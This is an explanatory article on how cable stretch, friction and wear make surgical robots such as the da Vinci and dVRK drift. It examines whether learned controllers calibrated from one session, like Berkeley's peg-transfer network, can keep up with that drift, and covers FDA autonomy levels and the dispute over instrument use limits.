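# Robotic surgery and mechanical wear: can learned control adapt as surgeons do?

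## Why does wear matter more to a learned controller than to a surgeon?

In most hospitals, robotic surgery is keyhole surgery performed through a machine. The surgeon sits at a console, watches the inside of the patient's body through a camera and moves a pair of hand controls. Beside the operating table, mechanical arms copy the surgeon's hand movements, using slender instruments that pass through small incisions. Engineers call this teleoperation. The most common system is the da Vinci, made by Intuitive Surgical. *Caveats on the first-generation da Vinci Research Kit* (Cui, Cartucho and colleagues, 2022) reports that more than 6,700 da Vinci systems are in clinical use and that they have performed more than 10 million operations over twenty years.

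Thin cables move the robot's instruments, and these cables stretch, rub and loosen with use. After months of work, the same command puts the tip of the tool in a slightly different place. Hardware drift here means any gradual, lasting change in how a robot's mechanism responds to the same command. A surgeon at the console can largely ignore it, because surgeons steer by the camera image and move a little further when the tool falls short. A program that steers the same robot may not make this correction, and if it learned the task from recordings, the robot has changed since they were made.

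Most of the experiments on this problem use the da Vinci Research Kit (dVRK), which combines arms from retired first-generation da Vinci robots with open control software. The scheme began in 2012, and Cui and colleagues counted more than 40 research groups in ten countries that had benefited from it. Because the arms are old and have already been used clinically, they are well suited to studying wear but imperfectly represent a new hospital robot.

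### From the hand controls to the tool tip

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates surgical robots, and its *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems* lists their usual parts: a console, a bedside cart with three or four hinged arms, and a separate cart for supporting equipment. Each instrument is a long shaft with a small wrist and a pair of jaws or blades at the end. The shaft enters the body through a cannula, a tube that lines the incision, and the arm pivots the shaft about that point to avoid dragging on the body wall.

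Four joints position the shaft. Two swing it about the pivot, one slides it in and out, and one rolls it about its own axis. The wrist and jaws add further joints, which vary by instrument type. *Stable Tracking-in-the-Loop Control of Cable-Driven Surgical Manipulators* (Joglekar, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the surgical camera shows only the joints near the tip, not the four that position the shaft.

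A motor strong enough to close the jaws would not fit in the wrist of a tool that has to pass through a small incision, so the motors sit outside the body and cables carry their pull along the shaft. *Efficient Data-driven Joint-level Calibration of Cable-driven Surgical Robots* (2024) credits this design with the light, compact arms and tools of the dVRK and of RAVEN-II, another research robot. The encoders, which are sensors of rotation, sit next to the motors because there is room for them there, and because the instrument, which staff must sterilise and eventually discard, then needs no delicate position sensors. The encoders therefore measure the rotation of the motors, and the robot has to infer the angles of the joints at the far end of the cables.

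### One command through the chain

When a controller, whether a person or a program, calls for the tool tip to move to a certain point, software first works out which joint angles would put it there. It does this by reversing the kinematics, the geometry that converts joint angles into the tip's position and orientation. The software then converts the joint angles into motor angles, using the known gear ratios and the way the cables couple one joint to another. The motors turn until the encoders show the right values, pulling the cables that bend the joints and move the tip, but the tip may not reach the requested point.

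To report where the tip is, the robot runs the same calculation forwards, from encoder to joint angle to tip. No sensor in this chain measures the tip itself. Joglekar and colleagues write each true joint angle as the reading plus an error. If r is the readings, e the errors and f the kinematics, the robot reports the tip at f(r) when it is really at f(r + e). Small errors in the joints near the pivot matter a lot because the shaft's length multiplies them. If the tip is 100 mm beyond the pivot, a one-degree error there moves it sideways by about 1.7 mm.

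Errors can enter at several points along the chain:

- *The starting value.* On the dVRK a second sensor, a potentiometer, helps to establish the absolute position from which the encoder counts. Cui and colleagues warn that its calibration values change over time.
- *The cable.* Friction and stretch leave the joint behind the motor. Wear adds slack, so that the motor turns a little before the joint moves at all. Lost motion of this kind, when a joint reverses direction, is called backlash.
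- *The geometry.* The standard kinematic model assumes that neighbouring joint axes meet certain exact angles. Real instruments depart from them, and damage adds to the departure.
- *The shaft.* It bends when tissue pushes on it, and it has some play inside the cannula. The encoders register neither.
- *The camera.* A program that picks its target from an image must convert the target into the robot's own coordinates, and an error in the conversion shifts the target.

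Joint errors add up at the tip of the instrument. Cui and colleagues cite differences of up to 1.02 mm between the reported and true positions of the dVRK's tip, while robotic surgery requires accuracy better than a millimetre. The discrepancy can look much worse for a single joint, where Joglekar and colleagues give an average error of around ten degrees for the roll of the tool.

The usual remedy is calibration, which means measuring the gap between commanded and true position and correcting for it. In the standard procedure that Cui and colleagues describe, engineers choose a mathematical model that links encoder readings to true joint positions. They drive the robot through many positions while an outside instrument, such as an optical tracker, records where it really goes, and then fit the model to the measurements. Whether the model is a straight line or a neural network, it describes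 the robot at the time of the measurements. One drawback they list is that a fixed model cannot correct for further cable wear.

### Four time scales of change

Several different things make the same command produce a different result, and they call for different remedies.

Hysteresis acts within seconds and makes a joint's position depend on its earlier motions as well as the present command. A wrist commanded to 30 degrees may stop at a slightly different angle depending on whether it approaches from below or above, because friction holds the cable differently in each case. The robot itself has not changed between the two motions, so hysteresis is not drift. A model that takes in the last few seconds of motion can predict it.

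Swapping an instrument changes the robot in one step, since the new instrument has its own cable tension, friction and small deviations from the design. The change lasts as long as the instrument stays on the arm, but it happens all at once and everybody in the room knows when, so it is not drift. Researchers often use a swap as a substitute for wear because it takes minutes rather than months. Success after a swap is evidence that a controller can cope with a different machine, but it is weaker evidence that the controller can cope with a machine that changes slowly and without any signal.

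Creep, the slow and permanent stretching of a cable under load, happens over hours to months. Creep and the slack and changed friction that build up with it are hardware drift in the proper sense. Joglekar and colleagues name creep as the reason calibrations degrade. Hospitals retire each instrument after a limited number of uses, so its cables can stretch only so far, but the arm that holds the instrument stays in service.

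Damage such as a snapped cable or a bent shaft is lasting but sudden. The right response is usually to stop, and a controller that compensated for a failing cable could do harm by hiding the failure.

Hysteresis can widen over months as friction rises, and that widening is drift, although hysteresis itself is not. A controller can therefore predict the effects of the last few seconds of motion very well and still miss changes that have built up over months.

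### What a recording preserves

In robotics, a policy is a rule that maps what a robot senses to what it does next. Imitation learning derives this rule from human demonstrations. A surgeon performs a task by teleoperation many times while the system records the camera images and motions. Engineers then train a neural network on these recordings until it produces similar motions from similar images.

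Demonstrations record the robot's mechanical errors along with the surgeon's skill. Suppose that on the day of recording, a joint sat three degrees beyond its reading. To bring it to 40 degrees, the surgeon moved the controls until the tool looked right on the screen, at which point the reading was 37. The log holds 37, so a policy trained on logged positions will command 37. The policy succeeds as long as the error stays at three degrees, even though the robot is out of calibration. If the error grows to five degrees, the joint goes to 42 and misses by two. If a technician repairs the cable and removes the error, the joint stops at 37 and misses by three.

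If a joint's error is e₀ at the time of recording and e₁ at the time of use, the joint misses by e₁ − e₀, so the change in the error matters more than its size. Adding demonstrations does not help if they all come from the same robot in the same week, because each one has the same e₀.

How much of this miss reaches the patient depends on whether the robot checks its motion by camera along the way. In open-loop control, it completes the motion without checking. In closed-loop control, it uses the camera image to correct the motion while it is under way, so errors shrink before the tool arrives. Engineers also call it a closed loop when a motor follows its own encoder, but that loop does not correct errors in the cable beyond the encoder. A policy that issues one long movement to a stored position is fully exposed to drift. A policy that moves in small steps and uses a new camera image for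 each one is less exposed, but it still relies on a learned relation between the command and how far the tool moves, which wear changes.

In teleoperation, a human closes the control loop, which is the main reason a worn cable can cause problems for a program but go almost unnoticed by a surgeon. Operators at the University of California, Berkeley, unconsciously compensated for stretched cables on a robot whose automated controller missed its targets by millimetres, according to Jordan News' *The robot surgeon will see you now*.

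### Three meanings of "adapt"

Adapting to a worn robot can mean at least three different abilities, and a system may have one without the others, so it is too simple to say that surgeons adapt and programs do not. Suppose a tool must pick up a needle but lands two millimetres to the left of where it should.

A system *tolerates* the change if the task succeeds despite it. The tool still lands two millimetres to the left, but the jaws may open wide enough to catch the needle anyway, or the policy may have trained on recordings from many differently worn instruments and learned a grasp that works for all of them. Tolerance requires no measurement during use, but it fails when the error exceeds the margin.

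A system *corrects by feedback* if it detects the gap between tool and needle and closes it. When a computer does this through repeated small corrections based on camera images, it is called visual servoing. The controller does not need a model of why the tool was off. It also retains nothing from the correction, so the tool starts the next attempt two millimetres to the left again. If blood covers the lens, the correction stops.

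A system *learns the new machine*, or adapts online, if it changes its own parameters or internal estimates so that the next command already allows for the two millimetres. It bases these changes on the residual, the difference between what a model predicts and what the sensors then measure. Removing the camera after some practice shows whether a system has learned or only relied on feedback. A system that has learned still reaches the needle, at least for a while, but one that relied on feedback misses by the full two millimetres.

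Learning is the most powerful of these abilities, but it carries a risk that the others lack. The controller cannot tell from a residual alone what caused it. When tissue presses on the shaft and bends it, the tip shifts much as it would with a stretched cable, and the encoders read the same in both cases. If the controller treats the bend as wear, it will store a correction and then miss in the opposite direction once the tissue stops pressing.

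### How much surgical robots do on their own

In late 2026 very little of this affects patients, because surgeons still steer the instruments in nearly all robotic surgery. On its general page, the FDA even calls the typical device "not actually a robot", because it cannot operate without direct human control. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) provide the fullest count in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*. They searched the agency's records from 2015 to December 2023 and graded each system on a scale from 1 to 5.

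| Level | What the robot does | Systems (of 49) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 |
| 2 | Carries out preprogrammed actions for a specific task | 4 |
| 3 | Generates a plan for the individual patient and carries it out under supervision | 3 |
| 4 and 5 | Operates with high or full autonomy | 0 |

The level 3 systems mill bone, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles. The da Vinci is at level 1. Only two of the 49 systems had machine-learning features on record with the FDA, and those features helped with tasks such as registering the patient's position, moving the camera and measuring distances.

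The count is three years old, but more recent accounts support its main finding. In *Surgery 4.0*, a perspective paper from August, Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026) still place most robotic surgery at level 1. They rate bone milling at level 4, where Lee and colleagues chose level 3, but this is a disagreement about labels. They also put laser eye surgery at level 4. In both procedures, the surgeon approves a plan or sets the parameters and the machine carries out a programmed sequence, so neither involves a learned policy operating on soft tissue.

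Such learned policies exist in laboratories. In 2025, researchers at Johns Hopkins University reported that SRT-H, a system that learned from videos of surgeons, had completed a gallbladder-removal procedure on all eight gallbladders tested, which were outside the body. Nordqvist (2026), in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*, cites both that result and a May 2026 review in *Nature Reviews Urology*, which found that the more advanced demonstrations were confined to tissue outside the body and preclinical animal models.

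In September 2026 the FDA issued draft guidance on what manufacturers should submit for robotic surgical devices. *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026) lists instrument motion and position control among the guidance's criteria. On 2 and 3 December the agency held a public workshop on robots with autonomous or remote capabilities. By then it had authorised more than 50 robotic systems, according to *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*, published by RAPS, the professional society for regulatory specialists. The workshop's stated purpose was to help the agency better understand how people use such devices and to support the evaluation of their benefits and risks (FDA, *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities*, 2026).

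## What wears in a surgical robot, and how far does it move the tool?

Most of the wear that affects accuracy happens in the cables and in the small pulleys that guide them. Each cable is a miniature wire rope. On the research robot RAVEN-II, it has seven strands of 19 steel wires each, twisted together, and the thinner of the two cable sizes is 0.61 mm across. In *Cable Driven Robots*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Washington, Miyasaka (2017) measured how these cables stretch, rub and break.

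### Stretch and lost tension

A loaded cable can stretch both elastically and permanently. Elastic stretch disappears when the load is removed. For example, when Miyasaka hung a weight of about 4 kg from 0.8 m of the thin cable, the cable lengthened by about 2.5 mm. To produce permanent stretch, Miyasaka pulled new cables to 200 N and released them 25 times in a row. The cables were slightly longer after each pull, but the gain shrank from one cycle to the next. Engineers therefore try to produce this early stretch before a cable goes into service, and *A Universal Wire Testing Machine* (2025) describes a rig that can do this. Creep follows under ordinary working loads and is much slower.

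A pair of cables typically drives each joint, one pulling in each direction, and both stay under tension at rest. If one cable lengthens more than the other, the joint turns, but if both lengthen equally, only the tension falls. If the tension drops so far that one cable goes slack, the joint develops backlash.

An uncorrected cable stretch *s* on a pulley of radius *r* turns the joint by *s/r* radians, which moves a point at distance *L* from the joint by about *L* × *s/r*. A stretch of 0.1 mm is roughly one part in 8,000 of a cable 0.8 m long. On a wrist pulley with a radius of 3 mm, it turns the joint by 0.033 radians, or 1.9 degrees, and moves a jaw tip 10 mm away by 0.33 mm. Joints nearer the base have larger pulleys but are also farther from the tool tip. With a pulley radius of 10 mm and a tip 100 mm away, the same stretch would move the tip by 1 mm.

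The acceptable error depends on the task. Cui and colleagues put the requirement for robotic surgery below one millimetre, so the jaw in the example would use up a third of the allowance. Paradis, Hwang and colleagues (2020) used a looser limit in *Intermittent Visual Servoing*, where they taught a dVRK to move small blocks between pegs, a standard training exercise for surgeons. They labelled the tool as having arrived once it was within 2 mm of the point where a human demonstrator had stopped. That limit was set for one laboratory exercise and is not a clinical standard. With a 2 mm limit, one wrist joint could absorb 0.6 mm of stretch before the jaw tip was out of tolerance, provided that every other joint was perfect.

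### Friction, fatigue and coupling

A cable loses some of its pull at every pulley it passes. Miyasaka ran cables over boards carrying up to 19 pulleys and varied the speed, the tension and the angle through which the cable wrapped around each pulley. Speed made no difference within the range that RAVEN-II uses. Friction rose with the tension, the wrap angle and the number of pulleys. For *n* of the robot's smallest pulleys, with an average wrap of *θ* degrees and a tension of *T* newtons, the fitted friction in newtons is

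*F* = *n* × [(0.0128 + 0.0000279 × (*θ* − 85)) × *T* + 0.0261].

A single cable on RAVEN-II passes up to 13 of these pulleys, with an average wrap of 70 degrees. At a tension of 20 N, the formula gives a loss of 3.6 N, nearly a fifth of the tension. The joint's hysteresis widens as this friction increases. Miyasaka measured new cables, however, and warned that wear and creep could change the values.

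The same thesis suggests which joints are most affected by friction and cable hysteresis. Miyasaka built both effects into a model of RAVEN-II and compared its estimates with readings from sensors mounted on the joints. For the joint that slides the instrument in and out, which has 1.4 m of cable and 25 pulleys, the average error was 40 to 70 percent lower than with a purely geometric calculation. The model brought almost no improvement for the first joint, which has 7 cm of thicker cable and no guide pulleys.

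*Efficient Data-driven Joint-level Calibration of Cable-driven Surgical Robots* reports the only direct comparison of drift between joints, from calibration experiments that included a six-hour run. The first joint, which has the shortest cable but carries the weight of the rest of the arm, lost more accuracy with time and load than the other two positioning joints. The second joint held its accuracy better over time, but its error rose considerably when the robot repeated its homing procedure, which finds its starting position. An operator who checked the robot only after a restart could easily mistake that increase for wear.

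Each time a section of cable runs over a pulley, it bends and straightens, and after enough cycles individual wires snap and the cable eventually breaks. Miyasaka drove cables back and forth over pulleys 7.6 mm in diameter, at tensions from 10 to 35 N, and threaded them through a hole in a thin steel sheet. Broken wires that stuck out touched the sheet and closed an electrical circuit, which gave a count of the fraying. The standard formula for fatigue life comes from much larger ropes. In the three set-ups where Miyasaka could apply it fully, the small cables lasted longer than it predicted. The refitted formula predicted their lives with an average error below 20 percent. A hospital or laboratory could use such a formula to replace cables before they snap, but not to estimate how far the tip has drifted by then.

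Errors also spread from one joint to another. The cables that work the jaws run past the wrist, so their path lengthens or shortens when the wrist bends. Software compensates by winding the jaw cables in or out in proportion to the wrist angle, but it calculates that angle only from the motor's position. If the wrist is 1.9 degrees away from the angle given by the motor's encoder, the compensation at the jaws is wrong too. Four motors drive the da Vinci's wrist and jaws in this coupled way (Chrysilla, Eusman and colleagues, 2019, *A Compliance Model to Improve the Accuracy of the da Vinci*). Coupling can be strong in more flexible designs. Miyasaka also studied the Roboscope, a prototype for operations at the base of the skull, and found that bending its main joint in one plane made its two tool arms bend out of that plane, although their own motors had not moved.

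### Collisions, sterilisation and the bending shaft

Paradis and colleagues report that instruments commonly collide during operations, and warn that these collisions can alter an instrument's cable properties enough to require recalibration if a program is controlling it. Sterilisation between patients, at high heat and pressure, degrades the instrument further. Paradis and colleagues give no figures for either effect. Some of the damage may come through friction, since Miyasaka lists lubrication, oxidation, temperature and humidity among the things that change it, and a steriliser is hot and wet. If so, an instrument's ageing depends partly on how many times staff clean it, and running a robot for hours on a laboratory bench would not reproduce that part of the ageing.

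Bending of the shaft gives a sense of scale, though it is not wear. Chrysilla and colleagues clamped a da Vinci instrument to a rigid beam, moved the first two joints in small steps and recorded the torque at 14 insertion depths. The tip could not move, so any rotation the encoders registered had to come from bending and from play between the shaft and the cannula. At a depth of 200 mm, their fitted stiffness implies that a sideways push of 1 N, the weight of a small apple, moves the tip by about 1.3 mm in one direction and 2.2 mm in the other. This is four to seven times the shift in the stretch example. The deflection disappears when the force is removed, so anyone measuring drift has to do so while the tool touches nothing, or first subtract the bending.

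Total errors are larger still. *AI-Enhanced Control for Surgical Robots*, a 2026 doctoral thesis from the University of Washington, puts the error in RAVEN-II's reported tip position at up to 10 mm. Paradis and colleagues cite up to 6 mm for instruments on the dVRK, while Cui and colleagues quote 1.02 mm for the same platform. The figures differ partly because the instruments and measurement methods differ. All three also combine wear with hysteresis, imperfect geometry and calibration errors that were present from the start, so they are only upper limits on drift.

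### How often instruments fail

Hospitals have better records of instruments that stopped working than of instruments that became less accurate. In *Instrument Life for Robot-assisted Laparoscopic Radical Prostatectomy and Partial Nephrectomy*, Ludwig, Gorin and colleagues (2015) looked back at how often surgeons had to exchange an instrument during an operation. The study covered 1,579 prostate removals and 313 partial kidney removals at one centre in Baltimore between January 2011 and October 2014, according to Kanda Swamy's summary, *How often are instruments changed in RALP RAPN*. At the time, each instrument had a limit of ten uses.

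In prostate operations, surgeons exchanged the curved scissors in 12.4 percent of cases and each of the other three instruments in fewer than 2 percent. The rates for kidney operations were similar. If each exchange marked the end of a pair of scissors and the risk was the same at every use, only about 27 percent of scissors would have lasted ten uses (0.876¹⁰ ≈ 0.27). At an exchange rate of 2 percent, about 82 percent of instruments would have lasted that long. Ludwig and colleagues concluded that the scissors' true life was shorter than ten uses, while the other instruments might last for many more.

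These numbers are a weak guide to cable wear. Scissors go blunt, and this type also carries an electric current for sealing tissue, so surgeons have reasons to replace them that are unrelated to the cables. Handling also seems to matter. Surgeons exchanged one type of grasping forceps less often as they gained experience, and Kanda Swamy suggests this may be because they stopped using techniques that wore the forceps out. Gradual drift would hardly affect the exchange rate, because a surgeon who unknowingly compensates for an instrument's loose wrist has no reason to ask for a new one.

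National data have the same bias towards visible failures. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, a 2026 review, summarises an analysis by Alemzadeh and colleagues of reports to the FDA from 2000 to 2013. The FDA received 10,624 reports over an estimated 1.75 million robotic procedures, or about six per thousand. Of these, 8,061 concerned device malfunctions, 1,391 injuries and 144 deaths. The most common specific failure, at 14.7 percent, was a piece of a burnt or broken instrument falling into the patient. In about a tenth of the events, the team had to restart the system, switch to another surgical technique or reschedule the operation. The review lists categories for electrical arcing, unintended activation and video faults, but none for a tool that is a millimetre out of position.

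Broken cables do appear in smaller series. *Intraoperative robotic surgical system-related problems in robot-assisted thoracoscopic surgery* describes 11 instrument-related problems in chest operations, five of them with staplers. Three of the other six were disconnected wires, one in a cautery spatula and two in grasping forceps. The spatula's joint lost some of its range of motion while the surgeon was freeing tissue, and the team then found the broken wire. Every instrument that failed in the series had to be replaced. Some breakages are harder to spot. *When seconds matter*, a 2026 review of emergency robotic surgery, mentions fragments that went unnoticed until a scan after the operation, and recommends a visual check of the jaws at every instrument exchange.

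### The ten-use limit and the dispute over it

Intuitive limits wear by limiting use. Each of its instruments contains a counter, typically set to ten, that drops by one every time the robot activates the instrument. At zero, the robot will no longer operate it. The count does not depend on the length or intensity of the operation or on the instrument's condition afterward, although hospitals may discard badly worn instruments sooner, according to *The environmental impact of multi-specialty robotic-assisted surgery*. Clip appliers instead have a limit of 100 closures, which is closer to a measure of mechanical work. At the average price Kanda Swamy gives, $2,500 per instrument, a limit of ten makes each use cost $250.

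In 2020, Intuitive introduced its Extended Use Program, which raised the limit from ten uses to between 12 and 18 for selected instruments on the newer da Vinci X and Xi robots. At least those instruments, then, could physically last more than ten uses.

By then another company, Rebotix, had worked out how to modify an instrument's circuit board and reset the counter. From June 2019 the repair firm Surgical Instrument Service (SIS) sold this service to about six hospitals for 40 percent less than the price of a new instrument. Intuitive wrote to the hospitals that they were breaching their contracts and that it might stop servicing their robots, and all of them gave up the service. SIS sued under US competition law in 2021. At the end of the trial in early 2025, the district court decided that SIS had to prove several additional facts about the market for instruments. SIS conceded that it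 had not done so, and the court entered judgment for Intuitive. On 13 August 2026 a federal appeals court reversed that judgment and sent the case back. Writing for the three judges in *Surgical Instrument Service Company, Inc. v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc*, Koh (2026) holds that the district court applied the wrong legal test. The ruling is about market power and does not address whether an instrument is safe on its eleventh use.

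Both sides' evidence on wear is thin. Intuitive attributes the counter to engineering limitations and patient safety. According to Koh, however, its marketing department chose the target number of uses, and the company tested safety only up to that number. Such tests can show that an instrument survives ten uses, but not when it stops being safe. Rebotix tested a representative sample through 29 uses and a smaller one through more than 50, and reported no material degradation in either. The instruments that SIS serviced also performed as expected over six months at six hospitals, with no evidence of harm to patients, but that period is too short to reveal rare failures. The judges also had to read the evidence presented in court in the light most favourable to SIS, so their account is not a neutral finding that the extra uses were safe.

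Drift may not be the main reason for limiting an instrument's life. *The MISLI-Drive, a modular sterilizable robotic driver for steerable laparoscopic instruments*, which presents a competing design, argues that the da Vinci's internal cables prevent staff from inspecting the inside of the instrument after cleaning it.

The useful evidence for a learned controller would be a record of one instrument's tip error at its first, fifth, tenth and later uses, with real operations and sterilisation in between. Hardly any study comes close. Miyasaka tested cables off the robot, some new and some on their way to fraying. Ludwig and colleagues counted replacements. Paradis and colleagues compared three differently worn instruments but did not follow any of them as it aged. Rebotix did follow instruments through many uses, but "no degradation" means that they passed a threshold test, and an instrument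 can pass such a test while its jaws drift by a few tenths of a millimetre. Nobody can therefore say with confidence how many millimetres a typical instrument drifts per use, or whether it drifts steadily or in jumps.

### Robots with fewer cables

Some designers avoid the problem by leaving out the cables. *A new modular mechanism that allows full detachability and cleaning* presents the SATA grasper, a steerable keyhole instrument without the roughly 20 parts that guide and tension the cables on the driving side of a da Vinci instrument. After 60 training exercises and at least 70 rounds of dismantling and reassembly, its designers inspected the parts and found no wear. They infer that it could last for 30 procedures with a safety margin of two. But training exercises are gentler than surgery, and inspecting the parts for wear does not measure where the tip goes.

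Stiff mechanisms can be extremely accurate when the workspace is small. *High-Precision Surgical Robotic System for Intraocular Procedures* (Lai, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot for eye surgery whose arms consist of rigid links in parallel pairs. Geared motors turn the two main joints, a lead screw slides the instrument in and out, and a sensor on the rail measures that sliding motion directly instead of inferring it from the motor. Backlash in the joints moved the tool tip by about 0.0002 mm. After calibration, the average tip error was 0.053 mm, about a sixth of the shift that 0.1 mm of cable stretch causes in the earlier example. Most of the assembly error that calibration had to remove came from the connection between the arm and the tool holder, so changing an instrument can still shift the tip even without cables.

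Larger rigid arms do less well. In *Physically Constrained Kinematic Calibration for High-Precision Robotic Needle Guidance*, Gollapudi, Maier and colleagues (2026) studied a conventional six-joint arm that guides needles into the body from outside. With the manufacturer's geometry, its typical error over 60 test positions was 1.05 mm, and calibration reduced this only to 0.87 mm. They attribute the remaining error mainly to joints that give slightly under load, to sagging under gravity and to jitter in the tracking equipment. Calibration was far more effective against a fixed fault, cutting the error from 3.22 mm to 0.73 mm in a separate data set with deliberately offset joint angles.

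Designers adopted cables to drive a wrist through a keyhole incision. Neither robot has to do this, because the needle arm stays outside the patient and the eye robot's instruments need no wrist.

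## Can a model trained once correct the robot's errors, and for how long?

In 2021 *The New York Times*, in an article syndicated in Jordan News, reported on a dVRK at the University of California, Berkeley, that moved small plastic rings from peg to peg on its own. Human operators of this robot unconsciously compensated for cables stretched by months and years of use, but its automated controller did not, so it missed. To correct the misses, the team built a new neural network that the newspaper said learned how much precision the robot was losing "with each passing day". Brijen Thananjeyan, a doctoral student on the team, said, "It learns how the robot's joints evolve over time."

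According to this account, a learned controller was already keeping up with wear in 2021, and others repeated it. *Medical AI Gets a Grip*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, praised the work as an example of handling concept drift, in which a relation that a model has learned gradually stops being true.

The research behind the story is more modest. The article names no paper, but its description fits *Automating Surgical Peg Transfer* (Hwang, Ichnowski and colleagues, 2020). That paper's method of correcting the joints comes largely from an earlier paper by the same group, *Efficiently Calibrating Cable-Driven Surgical Robots with RGBD Fiducial Sensing* (Hwang, Thananjeyan and colleagues, 2020). In both, a network learns the robot's errors from one session of measurements and does not change afterwards.

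### Measuring where the joints really are

To learn the errors, a network needs the true joint positions, which the encoders at the motors cannot supply. Earlier methods relied partly on people to correct the robot by hand. In *Fast and Reliable Autonomous Surgical Debridement with Cable-Driven Robots*, Seita, Krishnan and colleagues (2017) wrapped red tape around the tip of a dVRK instrument so that a stereo camera could follow it, and trained a network on 1,939 recorded positions. The robot then tried to touch the centres of printed circles. Wherever it missed, a person pushed the tip into place, and a second model learned these corrections. The average error was 4.55 mm with a simple geometric conversion from camera to robot, 2.14 mm with the network and 1.08 mm with both models.

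Seita and colleagues tested the result by having the robot pick up pumpkin seeds, which stood in for fragments of dead tissue. With the network alone, calibration errors caused 34 of 120 attempts to fail. With the manual corrections added, they caused one failure. The method worked because, as the team found, the robot's errors were systematic and repeatable. But the models did not account for earlier motions, so they could not correct hysteresis, and someone had to push the tool into place again for every new calibration.

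Hwang and colleagues automated the measurement. They fixed six coloured 3D-printed spheres to the instrument, two on the shaft and four on a small cross at the jaws. A depth camera, which records the distance and colour of each point, located each sphere to within about 0.32 mm. Software used the two spheres on the shaft to calculate the positions of the three joints that swing and slide the instrument. It used the other four to find the orientation of the jaws, and from that the roll of the shaft and the two wrist angles. Errors in the joint angles were below 0.6 degrees. The team put the cost of the markers at $20 and the camera at $1,000.

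Almost all of the error was in the last three joints. In one test, the two swinging joints were off by less than 0.1 degrees and the sliding joint by about a quarter of a millimetre. The roll joint and the first wrist joint were off by about 11 degrees and the second wrist joint by about 21. A command to either wrist joint also turned the other. The team therefore trained the network to correct only the last three joints.

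To collect training data, the robot stopped at a series of positions while the camera took a measurement at each. The team made two training sets, each in a single run. One had 1,800 samples from the straight horizontal and vertical movements of a pick-and-place task and took 31 minutes to collect. The other had 4,000 random positions and took 66 minutes.

### Correcting a command before sending it

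After comparing 13 ways of modelling the errors, the team chose a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence step by step and carries information forward as it goes. The network uses the current command and the previous four to predict the gap between the commanded and true joint angles. The earlier commands let it account for hysteresis. Accuracy improved with more earlier commands but levelled off at about four. Training took less than a minute.

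The network predicts where a joint will end up after a given command. To control the robot, software needs the reverse, the command that will bring the joint to a given angle. It finds this by trial and error before anything moves. If *d* is the desired angle, *c* the command under trial and *f*(*c*) the predicted angle, the software repeats the step

*c* ← *c* + 0.5 × (*d* − *f*(*c*))

three times, starting from *c* = *d*, and then sends the result to the robot.

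Suppose a wrist joint should move to 30 degrees, and the network predicts from recent motions that the joint will stop 4 degrees short of any command.

| Round | Command under trial | Predicted angle | Predicted shortfall | Next command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30° | 26° | 4° | 32° |
| 2 | 32° | 28° | 2° | 33° |
| 3 | 33° | 29° | 1° | 33.5° |

The robot receives a command of 33.5 degrees, and the joint stops at 29.5, half a degree from the target. Each further round would halve the remaining gap.

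Although the calculation runs in a loop, the control is still open-loop because no camera checks the joint's movement along the way. Suppose wear increases the shortfall from 4 degrees to 6. The network still predicts 4, the software still sends 33.5, and the joint stops at 27.5 degrees, 2.5 short of the target. The network's only input is the commands, so it cannot detect the change and makes the same prediction for the same five commands, however worn the robot is.

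### What the correction achieved

On pick-and-place movements that were not in the training data, the neural network's correction reduced the mean error at the tool tip from 2.96 mm to 0.65 mm and the largest error from 6.20 mm to 2.79 mm. The tip came within 2 mm of its target in 95.9 percent of pickups with the network and 14.1 percent without it. These figures cover only the errors of the last three joints, because the test used the measured positions of the first three. A plain linear model trained on the same movements reduced the mean error to 1.34 mm, which means much of the gain did not require a neural network.

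Hwang and colleagues then had the robot do a one-armed peg-transfer exercise, moving six blocks across a board of pegs and back. The robot took a new depth image between transfers to find the blocks, but did not use the camera to correct itself during a movement.

| Correction | Successful transfers | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67 of 170 | 39.4% |
| Network trained on random motions | 146 of 211 | 69.2% |
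| Network trained on task motions | 232 of 240 | 96.7% |

The network in the middle row was trained on more than twice as many samples from the same robot as the one below it, but it failed to pick up a block 58 times, while the network trained on task motions never did. More data of the same kind would probably not have closed the gap. The random set consisted of jumps between unrelated positions, so the network had learned how the joints behave after such jumps, but the exercise required orderly movements along straight lines. Researchers call this kind of mismatch distribution shift.

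A calibrated robot can lose much of its accuracy when the task calls for different movements, even if its mechanism has not changed. A rise in error is therefore not enough to show that the cables have stretched.

In the follow-up study, Hwang and colleagues largely removed the need for task data. A person steered the robot through smooth, random motions while the system recorded closely spaced positions. The robot then replayed the motions with the spheres attached, which gave 1,355 samples in 18 minutes. During the exercise, the software divided each movement into steps of the same length as those in the training data. The robot completed 26 of 75 one-armed transfers without calibration and all 120 with it. With calibration, it also completed all 120 transfers in each of two harder, two-armed versions, and its success rate was at least as high as that of an experienced surgical resident.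 Random motions can therefore be enough for training if the steps between samples resemble those in the task.

### Seconds of memory, not months

The 1,800 task samples took 31 minutes to collect, or about one second each. At that pace, the last four commands the network receives cover about four seconds. The follow-up network receives five earlier commands, which cover about the same span. Neither network could have learned how much precision the robot was losing from day to day, because that would have required measurements from different days, and each training set for the first network came from one run.

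Hwang and colleagues wrote in their conclusion that "we did not notice issues with drift over time so far" and planned to study how the robot changes over longer periods. The follow-up paper mentions wear from use as one cause of inaccuracy in cable-driven robots, but reports no test of an old calibration on an older robot.

Thananjeyan's remark is still accurate if "over time" means over a few movements. The newspaper was also right that the robot's cables were old and that the network compensated for their condition. In the follow-up, the roll joint of the left arm was off by about 15 degrees, and this error varied by only about 1.4 degrees as the arm moved. A nearly constant offset might come from years of stretching or from a wrongly set zero point, and one training session removes it in either case.

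The Berkeley experiments therefore show that a trained model can correct for hysteresis and any lasting error present on the day of measurement. Correcting for drift would require retraining, which is practical because it takes 18 minutes of data and a minute of computing. How often a robot would need retraining depends on how quickly its calibration goes out of date.

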